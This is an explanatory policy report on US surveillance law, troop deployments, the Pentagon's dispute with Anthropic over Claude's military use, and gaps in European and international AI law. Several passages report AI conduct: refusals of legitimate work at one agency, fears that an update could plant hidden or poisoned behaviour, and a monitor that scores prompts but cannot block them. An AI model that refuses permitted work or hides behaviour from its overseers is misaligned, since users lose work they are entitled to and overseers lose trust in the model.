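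Orin Kerr, a law professor, had set out the main objections to the theory in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012). Courts traditionally examine each step of an investigation separately, so an officer can know in advance whether that step needs a warrant. Under the mosaic theory, a lawful step today can become part of an unlawful search next week. Judges would have to decide how many days are too many and which methods count. They would also need to decide whether to add three days of GPS tracking by one agency to a week of camera footage from another, and which evidence to throw out if the total is too high. Kerr thought legislatures were better placed to set such limits, since they can choose a number of days without deriving it from the Constitution.

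His objections are strong on practical grounds. The *Carpenter* majority drew its line at seven days and barely explained why six might be different. But if courts look at each step separately, no step in Anna's case is a search, and her protection depends on Congress, which has failed to agree on Section 702 for most of 2026.

Kerr's question about adding up the work of several agencies matters most for linked databases, and the leading cases barely address it. The courts in *Maynard*, *Carpenter* and the Baltimore case each considered one tool that followed people over time. Linking a tax address to a health record and a purchased location history creates a different kind of mosaic. The IRS case did not settle the question either, because the judges could rely on a specific law about tax data, and no such law covers most purchased data.

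### Soldiers on American streets

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress allows it. The main exception is the Insurrection Act. The National Guard, a part-time force that state governors normally command, is subject to the 1878 act only when the president takes control of it.

Trump did that in Los Angeles in June 2025, sending 4,000 Guard members and about 700 Marines after protests against immigration raids. His administration said that some of the demonstrations were violent and that federal staff and buildings needed protection. It used a rarely invoked law that applies in an invasion, in a rebellion, or when the president cannot enforce the law "with the regular forces". The Ninth Circuit at first let the deployment continue and deferred heavily to the president. Judges then relied on that decision,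 and on data that the Justice Department later admitted was false, to let troops into Portland, according to the Los Angeles Times' *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard* (2026).

The Supreme Court changed course on 23 December 2025, in a case about Chicago, when it concluded that "regular forces" probably means the army, so a president may call up the Guard on this ground only if the army cannot do the job. Troops left Los Angeles that month. On 23 October 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled by two to one that the Los Angeles deployment had been unlawful. The majority wrote that a rebellion must be violent, armed, organised and directed against the government as a whole. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Trump's National Guard deployment to LA was unlawful, court rules* reports that the dissenting judge, a Trump appointee, thought the court should not have ruled because the administration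 wanted to drop its appeal.

The ruling had little immediate effect because the troops had left ten months earlier. Somin (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, still considers it important because it confirms that courts can review such decisions and owe the president only limited deference. That may help the next city that sues. The case also shows how long a court can take to rule firmly on soldiers already on the streets.

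In Washington, D.C., which has no governor, the president commands the Guard directly. He sent troops there in August 2025 to fight crime. They numbered about 5,000 at their peak this summer and patrolled neighbourhoods, supported arrests and helped with cleaning, according to an Associated Press story reported by Sky News Arabia. A judge found the deployment unlawful in November 2025, but the D.C. Circuit let it continue during the appeal. At a hearing on 14 October 2026, Judge Pillard asked how the deployment could be consistent with the 1878 law. Judge Judith Rogers asked what limits the president's powers, and the government's lawyer said the president must be using the Guard to help civilian authorities. That would be a weak limit, since almost any policing could count as help. The troops were still there later that month, according to UA.News' *US court rules Trump's California National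 Guard deployment unlawful*.

The administration has gone further at the Mexican border, declaring large areas "national defense areas", which let soldiers detain anyone who entered them. In 2026 the Justice Department issued a memo defending military arrests of migrants. In *posse comitatus*, a series of posts on the news site Techdirt, Cushing and Masnick call these areas a way around the 1878 law.

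### Where the databases meet the troops

Some links between military surveillance and civilian policing are public and legal. Congress lets the armed forces give police information from their normal operations if it may be relevant to a crime, though soldiers generally may not take part in searches or arrests. A Pentagon inspector general's report released in 2016 found that military drones had flown fewer than 20 missions for civilian authorities in about nine years, all lawful. In March 2025 Reuters reported that the Pentagon had assigned two of its satellite agencies to watch the Mexican border. One was the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, whose staff rely on automation to keep up with the volume of images.

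Some civilian agencies also use military equipment. Customs and Border Protection, for example, owns unarmed Predator drones and flew them over Los Angeles during the protests of June 2025. The Posse Comitatus Act does not apply to the agency because it is not part of the armed forces.

The best-documented contact between soldiers and immigration databases is clerical. In summer 2025 the Pentagon approved up to 1,700 Guard members to help ICE with transport and paperwork in about 20 states. A defence official told Fox News that this could include taking fingerprints, photographs and DNA swabs from people in detention. In this role soldiers supply data to the system but do not receive targets from it. Their help could increase arrests, however, by freeing ICE officers to look for people.

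The records may also have guided soldiers indirectly. Troops in Los Angeles protected ICE officers during raids, and ICE uses linked data to find people. If an officer chose an address from a database and a soldier stood guard outside, the data, the software and the armed forces all contributed to the same arrest. The public record does not show whether or how often this happened. There is also no public evidence that any soldier in an American city received a list of people to detain from Palantir's tools, tax files or purchased data, so for now that remains a fear about what the government could do with its systems.

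The lawsuits would be unlikely to reveal such a list. Judge Pillard sat on both the panel that ruled on the tax addresses and the one that heard the Washington case. The plaintiffs in the tax case complained of unlawful disclosure, so the judges examined how the IRS answered requests. The Washington case was about the president's power to deploy troops. Neither case required the government to say whether anyone had given the addresses to the soldiers.

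## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its language model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal weapons that act without human involvement. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, declared the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts, winning in California in August and losing in Washington in September. Court records from the lawsuits show how little an AI company can see of what a military does with its model. The two uses Anthropic refused are also narrower than the public debate suggests.

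### What a language model adds to Maven

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to find vehicles and buildings in drone video. Google supplied some of the AI, but after employees protested, it decided in 2018 not to renew its contract. Palantir later built the Maven Smart System, the military's targeting platform.

Computer vision can draw a box around a lorry in an image, but it can't read an intercepted message about where the lorry is going. A general language model can read that message and several hundred others, summarise them, answer an officer's questions about them and draft the resulting order. This makes it faster to draw conclusions from intelligence, but the model's mistakes are harder to spot than a vision system's. An officer can spot a misplaced box by looking at the image, but can only check a fluent summary by reading the messages it was meant to replace.

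US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national-security work, through other companies' platforms. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and xAI also agreed that year to develop military prototypes.

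Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these bans as a security risk at the time. After vetting Anthropic for 18 months, it cleared the company for Top Secret work while the bans were in force.

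### The demand and the two refusals

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon asked for an all-lawful-purposes clause, a contract term that lets a government use an AI model for anything the law permits. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put such a clause in every department contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans.

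Amodei argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. More reliable models would weaken the objection to weapons but not the one to surveillance, because a more capable model is also better at surveillance.

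Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said he had many other suppliers, none of which would ever hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would bar it from defence work as a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The second threat implied that the department needed a product the first would have treated as a danger.

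Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing six months for departments such as Hegseth's to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying the decision, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

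### Two courts, two answers

Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, heard the challenge to one designation along with the orders of 27 February. The law behind that designation concerns the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a military system. Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. The evidence showed that once Claude is on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic can't change it, switch it off or see what anyone asks it.

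The government then argued that Anthropic might poison a future version of Claude, but conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model. According to Lin's order of 27 August, the only thing that still set Anthropic apart was the government's distrust of a company that had criticised it in the press. Lin ruled that punishing the company for that criticism violated the First Amendment. She also noted that officials were still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model for finding security flaws, which would be odd if they feared sabotage. Her ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

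The D.C. Circuit heard the challenge to the other designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. The judges were reluctant to take on "judicial management" of how the department gets vital AI "during an active military conflict", according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

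| | California, August | Washington, September |
|---|---|---|
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No, though the dissenting judge disagreed |
| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |
| What follows? | The first designation and the wider bans fall | The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain |

The rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says the Washington majority did not dispute Lin's finding that Anthropic had no bad motive. It held that the 2018 act doesn't require a bad motive, so a supplier can be a risk because of what its product might do. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic trains Claude and could in theory change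 its behaviour through updates. Every company that trains a model could do the same, so the reasoning could apply to any supplier the Pentagon comes to distrust.

The courts do contradict each other on retaliation. In their April order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the Washington judges traced the designation to Anthropic's refusal. Lin traced it to what Anthropic said publicly about the refusal. Dropping a supplier that rejects your terms is ordinary purchasing, but punishing it for complaining is retaliation. Anthropic's refusal and complaint came so close together that the record can support either reading. However, Hegseth's order of 27 February is easier to explain as punishment, because it covered contractors' dealings with Anthropic that were unrelated to the military.

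On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant a rehearing, but bases this forecast on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

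The Pentagon has largely stopped using Claude. In September it said it had stopped using Anthropic's products and removed them from Maven. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the department was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

### The Pentagon's case

Hegseth argued that the president and the American people, not "unelected tech executives", should decide what the armed forces do. Voters can't remove the head of an AI company as they can a president, and other companies may set different limits from Anthropic's. If one supplier can forbid the use of its product for mass surveillance, another can forbid its use to help an ally it dislikes, and the armed forces would then work under different private rules for each product they buy.

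Michael said in a sworn declaration that this was already a practical problem. He said Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans. An officer whose unit is under attack can't wait for the company to answer. The America First Policy Institute supports the Pentagon's position. In the institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier becoming essential to a mission and then keeping control over lawful uses of its product.

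The department also says it has no interest in the uses Anthropic fears. In February its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it did not want to use AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If the law already forbids mass surveillance, a company's ban adds little except giving the company a say in what the words mean. There is no settled definition of "mass" surveillance, so accepting the ban would invite arguments between the department and its supplier about every large database.

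Another danger is that a model will refuse to work when it is needed. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the Washington majority's opinion, worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority had some evidence for this. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and the court found that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use.

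In his November interview, Michael added that the Pentagon's suppliers include weapons makers, who need to use AI to develop weapons. He said Anthropic's terms forbade using its AI for weapons development or battlefield management. The restrictions he described are broader than the two bans in the court record, although Anthropic had more restrictions before the negotiations.

### The replies

Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon, not a private company, makes military decisions. It said it had never objected to a particular operation, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Declining to sell something is not a veto if the buyer can get it elsewhere, and Hegseth had said he could. The objection would be stronger if one company supplied nearly all military AI, or if every supplier insisted on the same limits.

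The parties also disagree about whether Anthropic tried to control operations. Michael complained in his memo that Anthropic had questioned the use of its technology during active operations. Lin found that an unnamed executive had made a comment to another software supplier, that nobody at Anthropic had tried to stop the use, and that Amodei had told the department he had no objection. The phone call in the middle of a battle was part of an offer to relax the bans in some cases, though it would still have been a poor way to run an operation.

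If mass surveillance of Americans is illegal, as Parnell said, a contract that bans it doesn't stop the Pentagon from doing anything lawful. The ban matters only for mass surveillance that is legal, and there is a good deal of that, since agencies can buy location data on millions of people without a warrant. Anthropic was therefore trying to forbid some things that Congress has not. One can agree with Anthropic about surveillance and still be uneasy that a company was setting the limit.

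The argument about refusals confuses Anthropic's contract terms with Claude's training. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce the two bans in its contract, so they could not make Claude stop in the middle of an operation. Claude can refuse a request because of how Anthropic trained it. The documented refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The danger Katsas described is therefore a good reason to test models under realistic conditions and ask for versions that refuse less, but deleting the two bans would not have reduced it.

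Testing is also the main answer to the fear that Anthropic could hide harmful behaviour in an update. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new Claude model before anyone uses it operationally, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises the tests. But testers can only find behaviour that they think to provoke, and a company that wanted to hide something in a model would know that. Lin argued that nothing suggested Anthropic wanted to do this, and that the same worry applies to its competitors.

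Some of the people who disagree with Hegseth once ran the institutions he speaks for. In October, former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former national-security officials and a group of Catholic theologians urged the full court to rehear the case. Between them, they argued that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI and conforms with Catholic teaching (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). Clearinghouse's docket shows that former service secretaries, retired senior officers, 149 former judges and employees of OpenAI and Google had backed the company in March. Former officials aren't responsible for current operations, but their support makes it hard to present the dispute as one between the military and Silicon Valley.

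Trade associations for government contractors, arguing more from self-interest, told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment without any prior findings or process. Anthropic could survive the measures. It had warned that they might cost it billions of dollars in 2026, but it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). A small supplier that depended on defence work could not have risked refusing the Pentagon as Anthropic did.

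### What the contracts forbid

Several of the contract terms make sense only alongside Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012. The 2023 version requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a human to approve each attack, though people often describe it that way. A commander might meet the standard by deciding when and where to release a weapon that then finds its own targets. The directive also requires realistic testing and, for many autonomous weapons, approval by senior officials both before development and before use in the field. The deputy secretary can waive that approval when the need is urgent. Since the directive is department policy rather than a statute, a defence secretary can change it without asking Congress.

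OpenAI made a deal for classified work on the day Hegseth's deadline expired, and soon published some of the wording. The contract allowed use for all lawful purposes, with limits that mostly referred to existing law. After critics pointed out how much existing law permits, OpenAI and the Pentagon amended the part on surveillance.

| Terms | On surveillance | On weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | No mass surveillance of Americans | No lethal autonomous warfare |
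| The clause the Pentagon demanded | Anything lawful | Anything lawful |
| OpenAI, first version | No "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information, in line with existing law | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control |
| OpenAI, amended | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased personal data | Same as the first version |

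The amendment on purchased data is a gain because it forbids something the law generally allows. But an agency that collects foreigners' messages and picks up Americans' replies can still say its surveillance of the Americans was not "intentional", the word the contract uses. OpenAI also said the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, could not use its services without a further change to the contract.

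The weapons clause in OpenAI's contract forbids less than it seems to, because it applies only where law or policy requires human control, and the main policy, a Pentagon directive, requires "appropriate" judgment instead. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so a later defence secretary could not loosen the clause by rewriting the directive. Fixing the rules at that date doesn't make the current standard stricter.

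In May 2026 the Pentagon reached agreements with eight technology companies. Hegseth's January order required the lawful-use wording in all such contracts, so these presumably contain it. A company that wants tighter limits now has to ask for them knowing that its competitors may have accepted looser ones.

Under an all-lawful-purposes clause, the government's own lawyers decide what is lawful, and a court reviews their view only if somebody finds out and sues. OpenAI's limits work in much the same way wherever they refer to existing law. Anthropic's bans were worded independently of existing law, so the company could have argued that the Pentagon had broken the contract even if it had broken no law.

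To make that argument, Anthropic would have had to know what the Pentagon was doing. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but according to Lin's order, Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. If the Pentagon committed a breach, it would therefore hold the best evidence of it. OpenAI says it is better placed to know, because its models run in the cloud with its own safety filters and staff with security clearances are involved. Those staff might notice a breach, though secrecy rules would limit whom they could tell. Microsoft had much the same problem in Israel, where it could see what storage its customer bought but not what happened in the war.

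A model's own refusals matter more when nobody outside can see how it is used, because they work without anyone watching. That is why a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates" drew attention when it appeared in Pentagon records released to The Intercept. The news site had sued for the Pentagon's signed contracts with AI companies and received a version of OpenAI's agreement containing the phrase. None of the released documents was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. OpenAI said it had rejected the phrase and that the final contract does not contain it, Biddle reports.

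The records do not show which account is right, but nobody disputes that the Pentagon made the request. The request is understandable, given the Pentagon's fear of a model that fails in combat, but it is a poor specification because a model that agreed to everything would meet it perfectly. A better specification would count both wrong refusals and the times the model complied with a request it should have questioned.

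### Iran, Minab and the space between the two bans

The United States went to war with Iran within hours of the break with Anthropic. The US military has confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict and says that humans make the final decisions, Fox News reports. CNBC reported that the Pentagon kept using Anthropic's models to support its operations, according to Freedom Bunker. Trump's order permitted this during a six-month phase-out. "Support" could mean anything from translating documents to ranking targets, which pose very different risks to civilians.

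During the war, a strike hit a school in Minab. Amnesty International called it an unlawful American strike that killed 156 people, 120 of them children, and Human Rights Watch said it should be investigated as a war crime. In June Bloomberg asked Amodei about Claude's reported role in targeting. He said that Anthropic did not know whether anyone had used Claude in connection with the strike, and that any such use would not have crossed the company's limits.

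There is no reason to doubt either half of that answer. Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, so it could hardly have known. The ban on mass surveillance of Americans would not have covered gathering data on the people at the school, who were not Americans, and the ban on autonomous weapons would not have covered the strike if an officer approved it. It remains unknown whether Claude had any part in the strike.

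The same reading would allow much more than one strike. Suppose an army used Claude to search the intercepted calls of an entire foreign population, score each person and propose thousands of them as targets, and an officer spent 20 seconds approving each name. Israeli officers have described roughly this process in Gaza. On their face, Anthropic's bans would permit all of it, because one covers only domestic surveillance and the other doesn't apply once a person approves the strike. OpenAI's limits have the same gap. Each ban addresses a single technology, but the most lethal combination described so far joins surveillance of foreigners to a decision that a human formally makes.

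Anthropic could reply that it never claimed to cover everything. Armies have to find the enemy, and spying on foreigners in wartime is normal and often lawful. A company that tried to write a full targeting code would be much more open to Hegseth's charge that it wanted to run the war. This is a reasonable defence of setting only two limits, but it leaves the protection of civilians abroad dependent on the laws of war and on whoever enforces them inside the armed forces.

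Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker described a related problem in 2024, two years before the dispute. Developers train general models on huge collections of text that include personal information about ordinary people, and nobody has a reliable way to keep that information from contributing to a model's answers. When an army builds such a model into its targeting, it brings in some of that personal information too. This happens without any official ordering surveillance, so a contract that forbids surveillance may not prevent it. Enemies can also plant false or harmful material in the public training data, hoping that a military model will learn from it.

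This argument rests on how developers train the models, and it would be stronger if someone had traced a mistaken strike to personal data that a model absorbed in training. But it implies that the Pentagon's worry about poisoned software should extend beyond Anthropic. Khlaaf and her colleagues concluded that military AI may need to stay entirely separate from commercial models and personal data. Armed forces would then have to build and maintain their own models, at great cost and probably with worse results for some years. The Pentagon has instead replaced one commercial supplier with others that accept its terms.

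## What the laws cover, what falls between them, and proposals to close the gaps

Anthropic's two bans left a gap between domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and most laws have a similar gap. European rules on AI and privacy contain a national-security exclusion, which exempts military, defence or intelligence uses. The law of armed conflict binds the military but has few rules on how an army gathers data about people before an attack.

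A hypothetical case shows where each set of rules stops applying. Suppose a member state of the European Union (EU) puts face-recognition cameras at its border crossings to spot wanted people. A year later, its military intelligence service searches the stored images for members of an armed group based across the border. It passes a match for one man to a drone unit, which follows his car and kills him.

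### The border police run the cameras

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is strictest at this stage. It classes this kind of face recognition as high-risk. When the rules for high-risk systems take effect, the manufacturer will have to test and document the system and build in logs. The police will have to assess how it affects people's rights and register it in a section of an EU database open only to regulators. Two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though a country may drop that requirement for border control if it considers the requirement disproportionate. The Act also restricts live face recognition by police in public places, but it does not count border-control areas as public places.

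EU data-protection law also applies. The border police need a stated purpose for the images, and in criminal investigations they may process face data only if it is strictly necessary. The national data-protection authority can inspect the system and order the police to stop using it, but this full oversight covers only the border police.

### Military intelligence searches the archive

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Recital 24, which explains how to read the article, makes the exclusion depend on each use of a system, even if the system also has a civilian purpose. If police borrow a military system, the Act applies to their use of it. The Act also applies when a border guard uses the border cameras to check a traveller, but not when an intelligence officer searches the pictures, even if the system is unchanged.

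The manufacturer's tests still exist, but they measured the software's performance at a different job. If the archive holds 3,000,000 faces, the service is looking for five men, and the software wrongly matches one face in 10,000, the search will produce about 300 wrong matches and at most five right ones. Fewer than 2% of the matches will be right. The same error rate did little harm at the border because 300 wrong matches a year is less than one a day, and an officer with the traveller and the passport present could resolve each one.

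Data-protection law has a similar limit. The police need a legal basis to hand over the images, but national legislation can supply one, and the intelligence service's use of them then generally falls outside EU law. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this exclusion in 2020, ruling that governments can't avoid EU privacy law just by citing national security when they make phone companies hand over data. But in the invented case the state took the pictures itself, so that ruling does little to help the people in them.

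The Council of Europe, a larger body separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI and human rights for signature in 2024. The treaty excludes national defence entirely. Governments may also choose not to apply it to national-security work, provided they respect international law and their own democratic institutions.

The older European Convention on Human Rights has no such general exclusion. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights required "end-to-end safeguards" for the bulk interception of messages: independent approval at the start, supervision during the operation and review afterwards. Of these rules, this comes closest to covering data as it moves through a chain. But the case was about messages, so someone would have to find out that an archive of faces had been searched, and then persuade the court to apply the same standard to it.

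### The drone unit acts

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, governs military strikes. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) lists its main duties as distinguishing civilians from combatants, avoiding disproportionate harm to civilians, and taking feasible precautions to protect them. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions adds that an attacker must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, whereas officials in Xinjiang treated people they couldn't check as suspects.

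These duties apply only in an armed conflict. Outside one, human-rights law allows the state to kill only as a last resort to protect life. The government that orders the strike is normally the first to decide which rules apply.

Article 36 of the same protocol requires states to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law. Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result. The reviewers would examine the drone and its missile, but they might not examine the cameras, because nobody bought those as a weapon. Lawyers disagree about whether software that only suggests a target counts as a means or method of warfare, so perhaps nobody reviewed the step that picked out this man.

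| Step | Main law | Who can inspect | What drops out of view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border police run the cameras | AI Act and EU data-protection law | AI and data-protection regulators | What the military later does with the images |
| Military intelligence searches the archive | National intelligence law and the European Convention on Human Rights | An intelligence inspector or court, if the country has one with the necessary powers | How often the software is wrong in this kind of search |
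| The drone unit strikes | Humanitarian law, or human-rights law outside an armed conflict | Commanders and military lawyers beforehand, prosecutors and courts afterwards | Where the match came from and how many others like it were wrong |

Nothing in this arrangement guarantees that the commander learns the 2% figure, although a careful service would look for more evidence than a face match and a careful commander would ask for it. The country could kill the wrong man even if each office followed its own rules. The European Court of Human Rights might not hear his family's case. In 2001 it refused to hear a case about NATO's bombing of Belgrade because the victims were outside the attacking states' jurisdiction. The court took a broader view of jurisdiction in its 2025 judgment on Russia's attacks in Ukraine, so it is no longer clear how far its protection extends.

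### Why governments wanted the exclusions

One reason is that the EU's founding treaty leaves national security as "the sole responsibility of each Member State", and governments would not have accepted an AI law that let the EU regulate their intelligence agencies. National parliaments can still write such rules themselves, so the treaty does not justify the lack of national rules.

Governments also need secrecy. A published description of what a system can recognise would help an enemy avoid it, and even a regulator's confidential file could leak. These risks are a good reason not to publish such details, but they are a weaker reason to refuse inspection. The AI Act already keeps police and border systems in a closed part of its database, and many countries have judges or inspectors with security clearances.

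The third reason, stated in Recital 24, is that public international law is a more suitable framework for lethal force. This argument works well for the strike, since a product-safety law designed for recruitment software and medical devices would be a poor guide to when an army may fire. But it doesn't work for the search that came before the strike, because humanitarian law barely regulates whose pictures an intelligence service may look through.

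### Two more years of talks in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. At a review conference that ended early on 21 November 2026, they agreed to give a group of government experts two years to draw up an instrument on such weapons. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the group will also recommend whether to make the instrument legally binding.

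About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and any of the 128 parties can block a decision, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* explains. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed starting treaty negotiations at once. Russia's procedural objections also led to some formal sessions being cancelled, according to the Greek site InfoCom (2026).

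The United States has long argued that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) replies that a commander who can't predict what a weapon will do can't be sure of obeying that law. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly, with limits on the rest. In October, 163 states at the UN General Assembly backed a call to negotiate an instrument. The Geneva result is a modest gain because the experts now have a mandate to write a text. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement", but the ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate a binding text.

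Some observers and former officers want states to consider negotiating outside the convention, where no single country could block them. States banned anti-personnel landmines that way in 1997. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have since left it because they fear Russia.

Even the ICRC's proposals would not cover the drone in the invented case, because an operator approved the strike. If the army later let the drone find the man's face and fire by itself, a treaty on autonomous weapons would cover the drone, but not the archive or the search.

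### Limits on buying and searching data

Amodei proposes closing the loophole that lets US agencies buy Americans' data in bulk. The simplest way would be to require agencies to get a court order before buying data that they would need a warrant to demand. The House of Representatives passed such a bill in 2024, by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate never voted on it.

The main objection to banning American agencies from buying the data is that foreign spies and private companies could still buy it. Location data also doesn't come sorted by nationality, so a ban that protects Americans might deprive analysts of data on foreigners too. This second problem seems manageable, because the Defense Intelligence Agency limits searches of the American part of its data.

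In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Chatrie v. United States* that police conducted a search when they made Google hand over location data for phones near a crime scene (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Because that case involved data the police had compelled Google to produce, an agency can still argue that the ruling doesn't apply to data it buys.

A limit on purchases would also not cover data the government already holds, such as tax files and border photographs. A limit on analysis could. Congress could require a judge's approval before an agency searches any large collection for a named American or scores everyone in it, wherever the data came from. Investigators would object that this slows them down when they are following a live threat, and an emergency exception would need its own check. The rule would also depend on agencies logging their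 searches honestly, and the FBI's filters for surveillance data have shown that logging is a weak point.

### What Congress might pass

Several senators proposed limits on military AI in 2026, partly in response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans* reports that Elissa Slotkin introduced her bill in March and argued that it could have prevented the dispute had it already been law. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* compares her bill with bills by fellow Democrats Kirsten Gillibrand and Adam Schiff. The Senate Armed Services Committee then added its own version to the 2027 defence authorisation bill.

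| Proposal | On the use of force | On surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act | No lethal strike by an autonomous system without human authorisation | No mass surveillance of Americans with AI |
| Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Restricts fully autonomous weapons and requires senior approval for some "high-consequence actions" | Restricts AI in domestic surveillance |
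| Schiff's HALO Act | A designated commander keeps authority, and the Pentagon records how it selects targets | No profiling based only on constitutionally protected activity |
| Senate committee's defence bill | "Appropriate levels of human judgment", with means to intervene and records of target selection | No monitoring, tracking, profiling or targeting of individuals in the United States |

Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, comes closest to dealing with combined systems. Its limits would also apply when the Pentagon gives other federal agencies intelligence, logistics or operational help, which is how military data or staff might reach immigration officers. It would protect whistleblowers too. But its ban on acquiring personal data would cover only methods that violate federal privacy protections, so the Pentagon could still buy any data it can legally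 buy now.

Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the committee's protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in the senators' separate bills, though the surveillance clause looks sweeping in the summary in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The less specific wording would give the Pentagon's lawyers more room to decide what counts as monitoring.

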